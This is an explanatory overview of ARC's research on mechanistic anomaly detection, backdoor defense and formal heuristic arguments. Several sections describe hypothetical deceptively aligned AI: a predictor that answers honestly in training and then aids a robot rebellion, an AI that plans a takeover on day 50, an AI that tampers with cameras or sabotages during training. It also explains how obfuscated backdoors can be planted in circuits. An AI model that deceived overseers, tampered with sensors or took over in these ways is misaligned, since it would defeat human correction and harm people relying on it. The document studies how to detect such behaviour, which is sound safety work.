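Xu contrasted this with ordinary anomaly detection in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). In ordinary anomaly detection, a factory might measure its products and discard any with unusual measurements. A mechanistic detector instead examines how the model arrives at its output. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any in its training data but adds them in the same way, the detector should not flag them. It should flag an ordinary input that the model handles in a new way.

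ARC worked through a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off under simple rules. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, travels diagonally across empty space. In the example, two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. A simple heuristic argument multiplies the chance that a glider forms in the right place by the chance that nothing blocks its path. It predicts a rate of 0.004%, which is too low but forty times the estimate that assumes independence. A computer checks whether a glider caused a particular pair of firings by inspecting the simulation for the five cells and a clear path.

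Christiano hoped to catch deceptive alignment in the same way. He imagined a video predictor whose real aim is to maximize paperclips. In training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, and after deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Its decision to be honest stays fixed during training, so its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary. After deployment they vary with its strategy, and a detector could flag this change. Developers who saw the flag could shut the model down and retrain it on that input. Christiano granted that this would not be enough if a shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not tell what the right answer was.

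### When an explanation covers too much

Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Suppose training ends on day 40. If the explanation of its good behavior is only that it follows its plan, the takeover has the same explanation. Xu answered that a proper explanation must include the reason the plan caused no harm in training, which is that the AI's check for whether it was day 50 always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies.

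An explanation may also include tampering as one mechanism among many, because a predictor may give tampering some small probability even on trusted data. The appendix to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a rule for this case. Suppose there are N separate mechanisms that make the diamond appear safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and developers are confident that bad mechanisms make up at most a fraction ε of the total. They don't know which ones are bad. They call a set S of mechanisms plausibly good if it accounts for nearly all of the effect:

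Σ p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the new input worst, and flags the input if that set leaves it unexplained. In the Game of Life, suppose gliders produce 99.99% of the extra pairs of firings and another pattern, the acorn, produces 0.01%. With ε at 0.1%, a set without acorns is still plausibly good, so the detector flags a pair that an acorn caused. Every plausibly good set includes gliders, so the detector accepts pairs that gliders caused.

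This rule can also flag harmless inputs. If ε is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally common ways of representing a diamond that stays put, the detector can leave out any one of them and flag the inputs that depend on it. ARC thought developers could manage this by preparing cleaner data, which would allow a smaller ε.

The rule fails completely if the detector may divide explanations in any way. For any new input, it could then pick a property that the input has but trusted inputs rarely have, drop the part of the explanation that covers inputs with that property, and flag the input. ARC hoped that a formal definition of heuristic arguments would rule out such divisions.

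### When the model does something new and harmless

The more serious false alarms come from good actions that the model never needed to take in training. If the trusted data contains no robberies, a clever defense of the diamond is also an unusual reason for the diamond to remain on camera, so the detector may flag the defense as readily as a fake video. Even a change in the date can cause false alarms. Xu pointed out that if all of a model's training data came from before 2024, a condition that held throughout training would change on January 1 of that year.

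Xu separated this from an easier problem in which new inputs come from the same source as the trusted data. After a million harmless samples, a mechanism that has never appeared should occur only about once in a million further inputs, so developers can flag everything new without raising many false alarms. That no longer holds if the world changes and new inputs stop resembling the trusted data.

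One commenter on Christiano's post thought that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug, for example, has no earlier successes to compare with, so nobody can ask whether it works for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason but could stay healthy for a new reason.

To separate those two questions, ARC proposed using more than one sensor. Suppose there is a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera. If nobody attempts a theft, or the AI foils one, both sensors show the diamond in place because it is safe. A thief who has taken it must fake each reading separately. The detector would therefore consider explanations that cover both the sensors' agreement on trusted data and each reading on the new input. Among these, it would look for one that explains as little as possible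 of the agreement on the new input. If a thief tampered with the sensors, an explanation can cover both faked readings without covering their agreement. But when the AI has foiled a theft, the explanation has to include how the defense kept the diamond safe, which already explains why the readings agree.

ARC put this proposal aside until it had a firmer definition of explanation. Christiano was more confident in the research direction than in this particular fix. He also thought false alarms mattered less for deceptive alignment, where it might be acceptable for people to examine every unfamiliar situation.

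### Can a computer find the reasons and tell them apart?

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. It saw finding explanations as the main technical risk, but planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its effort there, because it is hard to search for something without a precise definition.

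One reason for hope was that people did not need to understand the explanations. Much interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, has the harder aim of finding explanations that people can understand. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of its behavior can be written with no more numbers than that, a computer might find the explanation while training the model, adjusting both at each step.

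Some explanations are larger than the system they explain, however. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, while explaining some correlation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC argued that such a pattern causes a correlation only if it often forms by chance in the simulated grid, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC conjectured that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. It had no strong argument for this in the worst case, and no counterexample.

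Even with an explanation in hand, a detector needs a fast way to tell which mechanism produced an output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and asking whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n:

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

Every prime passes. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. They pass because of a series of coincidences among their factors. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a smiling face on camera, a prime to a happy person, and a Carmichael number to a faked video. A search for numbers that pass the test and also have some other rare property may find Carmichael numbers, just as a search for plans with good-looking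 results may find plans that involve tampering.

Mathematicians did not find fast tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. ARC saw no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to one of these, and the developers of a predictor might be in the same position.

ARC knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that a fast method could not tell apart. But failing to find such a pair is weak evidence that none exists, because that claim covers every possible circuit. ARC estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

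If the claim is false, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. Gradient descent cannot learn a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw, so no loss function would produce an honest reporter, even with perfect labels. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. One of ARC's fallbacks was to make sensors so robust that doing the task is easier than faking it. Another was to make them robust enough that only a deliberate attempt to fool them would succeed, and then to look for such attempts. A vaguer idea was to find a sense in which dangerous models always know what they are doing, and to check that real models do.

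Ramana Kumar, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that nothing could refute the whole approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, but by definition the explanation seems not to apply when the predictor knows this. Christiano answered that researchers could look for cases in which training produces a model with an elaborate plan to tamper, but no heuristic argument distinguishes that plan from normal behavior. Once they had working methods, they could also test them on backdoors.

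### A formal test with backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger, while it behaves as usual on nearly all others. Two distinct mechanisms then drive the model, and researchers can easily check whether a detector has told them apart. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the problem into a mathematical game about functions that output 0 or 1:

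1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must determine which it is.

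The defender can read the whole function but has to judge only one input, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal. The trigger is random because otherwise the attacker could take any two functions that rarely differ and choose an input on which they do, and there would be no way to tell which function was the original.

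If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins nearly always when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F), and may do no better than guessing when it is large.

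The defender learns a fresh function from a small random sample of the given function's outputs and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. With about 1/(5ε) samples, the chance of drawing any input on which f and f\* differ is at most one in five, so the fresh function usually resembles the original. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the given function's output. For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, the argument gives a failure rate of at most about 0.15%.

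A practical defender has limited time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a fast defender can protect that class. The reverse does not always hold, though their counterexample, a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, was artificial.

They also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing against backdoors in Boolean circuits, which can express essentially whatever neural networks can. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then makes a version of the key that works on every input except the trigger, hard-codes the opposite output for that input, and scrambles the circuit so that no fast algorithm can find the change.

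The result closest to mechanistic anomaly detection concerns decision trees. A decision tree looks at one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. If the trigger reached shallow leaves in both f and f\*, the two trees would disagree on too many inputs, so at least one of those leaves must be deep. The deep leaf is probably in f\*, because the attacker chose f before the trigger was picked at random, and random inputs seldom reach deep leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a depth of 30 or more. The defender follows the input down the tree and flags it if the leaf is too deep. This takes one evaluation and no random samples, so it is faster than any algorithm that learns the tree.

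Christiano and colleagues called such a defense mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. Extending it looks difficult. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for unusual activity at single gates would find none. An equivalent version of the formula contains a part that is almost never active except on the trigger, so the defender might first have to rewrite the formula.

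In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, f stands for a model that is cooperative throughout, f\* for a deceptive one and x\* for an input with clues that training is over. Training would remove frequent deception, so ε is probably small enough to make detection possible in principle. But the voting defense works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to deceive through careful reasoning. Training a new model could also produce the same deception. ARC concluded that the defense seemed to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

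ARC took the result about circuits seriously even though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce that cryptographic construction, because training does produce networks whose workings people struggle to understand. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the entire training process. A defender with the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger in the construction, and ARC hoped that information about training might help developers in the same way. The paper supports detection by mechanism for one simple class of functions, but gives a strong reason to doubt that such detection can work on arbitrary models when the defender sees only the finished model.

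Experiments on language models have also given mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors that use a model's internal features to flag test data unlike the training data. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked everywhere. These detectors used statistical scores, not heuristic arguments, so their failures are stronger evidence against the general idea of mechanistic anomaly detection than against ARC's own version, which nobody has built.

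### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on the theory team from October 2023 to January 2025 and published his doubts after he left, with ARC's support. Some concerned safe distillation, an easier problem that ARC often studied to avoid arguments over what counts as an anomaly. In this problem, developers trust a slow model T and train a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which U gives a different answer than T would, and the detector must flag it in about the time U takes to run.

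Matolcsi could not see how T would help. In chess, for example, T could be an exhaustive search through continuations, and U could be a neural network that plays very well. They would often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activity to parts of the search. Without such a match, it is unclear how to explain why they agree, or how to notice when U plays badly on purpose.

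Matolcsi's main worry about the general problem was that a detector would flag harmless novelty. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition could count this as normal and camera tampering as abnormal. He expected false alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

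ARC's proposed answer relied on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. Deleting half of a tamperer's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but saw little connection to heuristic arguments. The method could also miss a tamperer who hires people to do the work, because half of such a plan would tend to produce either a full deception or none. And it could wrongly flag an honest AI that protects the cameras from a thief, because removing half of its defenses would leave some cameras showing the truth and others a fake. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

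Matolcsi was also unsure that the method would catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model may behave well in training and betray people later for the same reason, to gain power. A definition of the usual reason broad enough to allow harmless novelty might also allow the betrayal. Xu's reply to the day-50 example partly answers this objection, since the model's judgment about whether it can get away with betrayal changes at the crucial moment. But a detector that flags every judgment that changes for the first time will also flag many innocent ones. The model might also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the trusted data would already contain the behavior that developers want to detect.

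An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among Matolcsi's most serious objections, but that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them. The researcher added that the case for the agenda did not depend on anomaly detection, because heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if ARC could apply them convincingly to neural networks, and ARC could revise its planned applications. In 2026, Christiano agreed that an AI which builds another AI to guard the vault cannot be certain that the new one is aligned. He said that ARC aims to align systems of the present kind, without promising that all later ones will be aligned too.

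### On the back burner

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from mid-2026, Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection as the one optional ingredient of ARC's plan. He thought it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating. Nobody had turned this hope, which sounded sensible when stated informally, into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Winer could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. The team had mostly postponed work on it while trying to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.

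Christiano gave a related reason when he returned in August 2026. He still believed that explanations of a model's regularities would help developers define loss functions in terms of what causes those regularities. But ARC had spent little time on this recently because he expected finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. ARC had also named finding explanations as its main risk in 2022. It was more hopeful then about checking whether an output fits an explanation, but by mid-2026 that task still had no precise mathematical statement.

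## What is a heuristic argument, and what did the 2022 paper achieve?

A heuristic argument supports an estimate with structured reasoning that falls short of proof, so further arguments can change the estimate. ARC's plan for anomaly detection depended on a formal definition of such arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for that definition in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (November 2022) but did not find it. They set out what it would have to do, compared their best candidate with those requirements, and posed the gaps as open problems.

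### Why neither proof nor sampling was enough

A proof that a network rarely gives dangerous answers would have to rule out every coincidence and hidden connection that could make the claim false. Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone could expect such proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks. They compared the problem to predicting how heat spreads through air, which one can do by treating the molecules as unrelated to one another. This method would give completely wrong answers if complex life arose in the system, so proving the prediction accurate would in effect require proving that such life is rare in it.

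AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove that conjecture about prime numbers in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. But a better prover helps only where a proof exists. Imagine a function f that assigns every whole number a 0 or a 1, with no pattern. Past the first hundred numbers, the running share of 1s will almost certainly stay above 1% forever. A proof would need some pattern in f, so the statement is probably true but unprovable. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such statements are everywhere, and that mathematicians seldom meet them because they work where there is structure to exploit.

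Sampling has a different weakness: it doesn't explain why a circuit behaves as it does. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs in a row, that is better evidence than any heuristic argument, because a heuristic argument may leave out something important. But sampling would give the same result if someone scrambled the circuit until nobody could follow it. An efficient proof that the scrambled circuit always outputs 1 would have to unscramble it.

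"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" calls sampling inductive and contrasts it with deduction from a system's structure. Suppose a thousand terms, chosen at random from a sum of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, all equal 7. Induction suggests that the rest are probably 7 too, giving an estimate of 7 × 2²⁵⁶. Deduction corrects the estimate only for the thousand terms already computed, which changes almost nothing, unless it can also use a reason the terms equal 7. Anomaly detection depends on finding such reasons, but ARC could not formally define the distinction between induction and deduction. Banning randomness does not capture it, because one can choose the samples with a fixed formula that looks random and learn no more about why the terms equal 7.

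Heuristic arguments would be as uncertain as the explanations that interpretability researchers look for, but a computer could check them as it checks a proof.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Mathematicians already reason in this way, though informally. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number below a large number N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" had nothing to do with each other, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so the number of pairs below N would be about

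N / (ln N)²

The only unproven step is treating the two events as unrelated. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. In general, it means guessing that the average of a product roughly equals the product of the averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y], until someone points out a connection between X and Y. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the principle in almost the same form in 2012, and they did not claim to have invented it.

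Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The correction for 5 is 15/16, and those for larger primes approach 1. Together, the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32.

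For N = 1,000,000, the first estimate is about 5,200 pairs and the corrected one is about 6,900, while the true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from using 1/ln N as the probability that each number is prime, although smaller numbers are prime more often. Accounting for this raises the estimate to about 8,250.

The method also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many twin primes. That probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the method has overlooked a connection between the numbers. For example, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is impossible because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

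The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, was still open in September 2026. Mathematicians had proved by 2014 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The OpenAI researcher Su Weijie used an AI model to lower that distance to 186, but he told 韩 (2026), in the interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture was still a long way off.

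Fermat's last theorem shows how much one new argument can change an estimate. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Presuming independence throughout gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. Further considerations lower the figure for n = 4 to 1.4%, then raise it to 2.2%. But for n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist and predicts about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic relation that ties every large solution to a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

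The authors sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously, because without formal rules they had no way to guard against their own bias.

### What the estimator takes in and gives back

A proof checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. If the proof is invalid, the checker stays neutral about the statement. A heuristic estimator must also run quickly, but it always gives a best guess. It receives a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a number:

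Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ)

The estimator takes a set of arguments about a quantity X because no single argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the guess should reflect both. With no arguments, the estimator returns a default guess. It can also estimate how likely a statement is if X is defined as 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false.

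Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator to have six properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The estimate of a constant c is c |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, some argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it |
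| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged |
| Invariance to repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because the authors had no definition of when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities.

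Linearity alone rules out some simple estimators. One such estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on X, and returns the midpoint. Suppose A and B are two bits whose definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. Each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each. The four products always add up to 1, so linearity requires their estimates to add up to 1 as well, but they add up to 2.

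The 2022 paper deliberately does not require that a valid argument always improve an estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no evidence favoring either value, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse.

An estimator can have all six properties and still be useless, so the authors added a separate goal. For an informal argument that X is about μ, such as the one for twin primes, there should be a formal version π for which

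Ẽ(X, π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

whatever other arguments anyone adds. A good argument, once stated, should survive any number of misleading ones. The authors planned to keep a private collection of test examples, so that nobody could succeed by building the expected answers into the estimator.

### Adding one correlation

Christiano and colleagues proposed starting with Boolean circuits, which combine input bits through operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when each input bit is set by a fair coin flip. When the output is rarely 1, a heuristic estimate could be much faster than sampling, because sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

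A circuit with two inputs is enough to show the method. Let x₁ and x₂ be fair bits, let y = x₁ OR x₂, and let the output be x₁ AND y. The bit y is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so its average is 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Presuming that x₁ and y are independent gives

1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

But y depends on x₁. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they tend to rise and fall together, and the average of their product is exactly the product of their averages plus their covariance. To find the covariance from the circuit's structure, write the OR as y = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and take the terms one at a time:

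- x₁ with itself: 1/4, the variance of a fair bit
- x₁ with x₂: 0, because they are separate coin flips
- x₁ with x₁x₂: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, the variance of x₁ times the average of x₂

The covariance of x₁ and y is therefore 1/4 + 0 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the corrected estimate is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. This is the true value, since x₁ AND y is 1 exactly when x₁ is 1.

### Covariance and cumulant propagation

Covariance propagation applies this correction throughout a circuit. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" describes it for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A cruder method, mean propagation, passes only averages forward. For such an input z, it estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

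Covariance propagation also carries a covariance for every pair of quantities. Write μ for an average and σ for a covariance. When the circuit multiplies quantities a and b to get k, the method computes the average of k, and its covariance with each earlier quantity j, as

μₖ = μₐμ_b + σₐ_b

σⱼₖ = σⱼₐμ_b + σⱼ_bμₐ

The formula for the average is exact if its inputs are right. The formula for the covariance is a guess, because it ignores any relation among a, b and j that does not show up between pairs of them. It is correct if the three follow a joint normal distribution.

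A circuit with n gates has about n² pairs of gates, which is too many to track in a large circuit. An argument π can therefore be a list of the pairs that matter, and the method sets every other covariance to 0. Combining two arguments means merging their lists.

Some relations involve three or more quantities at once. Let X and Y be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are unrelated, so means and covariances alone suggest that XYZ averages 0, but XYZ is always 1. Statisticians measure what is left over with a joint cumulant, which for three quantities is

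κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

In this example it equals 1. The cumulant of a single quantity is its average, the cumulant of a pair is their covariance, and cumulants of larger groups are defined similarly. Cumulant propagation carries the cumulants listed in the argument from gate to gate and presumes that all others are 0. ARC wrote that tracking more cumulants improved its estimates in practice, but it published no experiments. ARC returned to the method in 2026 to estimate the average outputs of neural networks.

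### Where the method breaks

Cumulant propagation has every property in the table except respect for proofs. It can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which can never be negative.

Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to 0 gives an average for (X − 2Y + Z)² of

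6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

If X and Z both correlate that strongly with Y, their covariance has to be at least 0.62. Assuming that X and Z are related only through Y gives a better guess, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate to 0.42.

Filling in missing covariances sensibly takes about n² steps, which some users could accept. Missing higher cumulants are harder to fill in. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the sixth cumulant is missing, cumulant propagation sets it to 0 and estimates the average of X⁶ at 1,515. But the average of X⁴ is 103, and because the variance is 1, the average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609. ARC knew of no general fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

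One could replace every negative estimate of a square with 0. Christiano and colleagues rejected this because it discards the information that went into the estimate, and a simple version also violates linearity.

The paper has no central theorem, and most of its proofs show that simple ideas fail. It proposes a definition of an estimator and six properties that an estimator should have. It leaves three problems open: finding any estimator with all six properties, formalizing as many convincing arguments as possible without letting in spurious ones, and finding better estimators for circuits.

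### Does everything happen for a reason?

Christiano and colleagues conjectured that if twin primes stopped appearing beyond some enormous number, it would not be pure coincidence, and some argument would make it plausible. They call an estimator sound if no set of arguments can permanently drive its estimated probability of a true statement to 0, because some further argument can always raise it again. A program that always accepts the longest argument is also sound, so soundness is interesting only for estimators that are reasonable in other ways.

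Their evidence came from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians later explained why. Primes and their powers, taken together, should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so primes alone must leave 3 more often. That argument relies on a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved in 2022. According to Yates, Alpöge announced a proof of a generalized version as well in November 2026.

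"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" suggested that most well-studied regularities have heuristic explanations, and that a determined search would usually find a missing one within months or years. This was an impression, not based on a count of cases. The paper's best candidate for an exception was the consistency of strong axiom systems. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some small chance of producing a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. Anyone who thinks the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent therefore needs an argument from their special structure, and the paper left open whether an ideal estimator would accept one.

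For finite systems, soundness asks too little. One can always explain why a circuit with n inputs outputs 1 everywhere by checking all 2ⁿ inputs, but then every step of the check is a coincidence of its own. The authors suggested scoring an explanation π of a fact φ roughly as

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where |π| is the length of the explanation. An exhaustive check makes the fact certain, so the logarithm is 0, but its length gives it a terrible score. The authors considered this exact formula unreasonable, since length is a crude measure of how surprising an argument is.

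### Objections and replies

Number theorists already had something close to a formal version of heuristic reasoning. The Cramér model replaces the primes with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x, and treats a statement as likely if it would hold for such a set. Christiano and colleagues argued that the model covers only a narrow range of questions, that mathematicians decide informally when to trust it, and that it underestimates the density of twin primes by the correction described above. Letting users add any known fact about the primes to the model would not help, because they could then reach any conclusion by choosing suitable facts.

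Earlier work had also assigned probabilities to unproved statements, including logical induction, a 2016 method that learns from its record of past predictions. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* argues that such a system would eventually learn to trust heuristic arguments after seeing them succeed, but that reading the argument about twin primes would not by itself change the system's estimate.

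The most damaging objection, which the 2022 paper itself raises, is that an estimator can reach a very bad estimate if somebody chooses its arguments selectively. For example, an infinite sum whose terms are 1/x^(2/3) with random signs is almost certainly finite, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who presents only positive terms can therefore push the estimate as high as they like, and an opponent can then use negative terms to push it just as far down.

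A debate between the two doesn't settle it either. If a third of the terms carry a factor of 2 and the rest a factor of −1, the sum is still finite, but each argument for a high value has more effect than the reply to it, so the estimate rises without limit. Correcting for this would require knowing how the arguments were selected, which the definition of an estimator doesn't include. The 2022 paper suggests that the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities such as these sums, but says that it would call the whole project into question if it extended to ordinary ones.

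For readers in AI safety, a more practical difficulty was that the paper was not explicitly about alignment, as Jenner (2022) noted when introducing it on the Alignment Forum in *ARC paper*. One reader found it hard to justify working on the problem except by deferring to a vision that ARC had not yet set out. The paper acknowledged that neither of its intended uses, estimating rare failures and eliciting latent knowledge, was straightforward, and it left the details to later articles. Christiano supplied some of them the same month in his account of anomaly detection.

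### The matrix completion prizes

In 2023 ARC turned the problem of missing covariances into a public contest. Suppose that each of n quantities is a weighted sum of independent inputs, and let the matrix A hold the weights. Then the matrix AAᵀ holds all the covariances. Computing one entry takes about n multiplications, so computing m entries takes about nm. A matrix is positive semidefinite (PSD) if it never implies a negative variance for any combination of the quantities. In *prizes for matrix completion problems*, ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions:

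- Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including its diagonal, can an algorithm tell in about nm steps whether any PSD matrix has those entries?
- Given A and a list of m positions, can an algorithm find in about nm steps a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

A solver could also win by using any hardness assumption from the published literature to show that no such algorithm exists. Small errors were acceptable, but the running time could grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so each extra decimal digit had to add about as much running time as the one before.

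Nobody fully solved either problem. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, three partial prizes of $500 went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis, and to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to computing a certain matrix norm. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not missed a simple solution. It guessed that there might be an algorithm whose running time grows as a power of the precision, but expected even that to be challenging. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024), published that January after the contest had closed, gives solutions of this weaker kind.

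By then ARC had another reason to lower its demands. Neyman had proved that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can combine the other desired properties with a strong form of respect for proofs, in which a single proof that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x must keep all the estimates of f(x) at 0 or above. If P = PP, fast algorithms could decide, for example, whether more than half of a circuit's possible inputs make it output 1, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. ARC settled for requiring only that the estimate respect a proof about one particular x once the estimator has received that proof.

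ARC expected to relax its requirements for covariances in the same way. An estimator could imply a negative variance for some combination of quantities, as long as it corrected the estimate when given a proof about that combination. It would then need a separate argument for each case, even where one general proof covers them all. ARC also kept looking for better conditions, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

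## How did the team test and sharpen the idea of an explanation between 2023 and early 2025?

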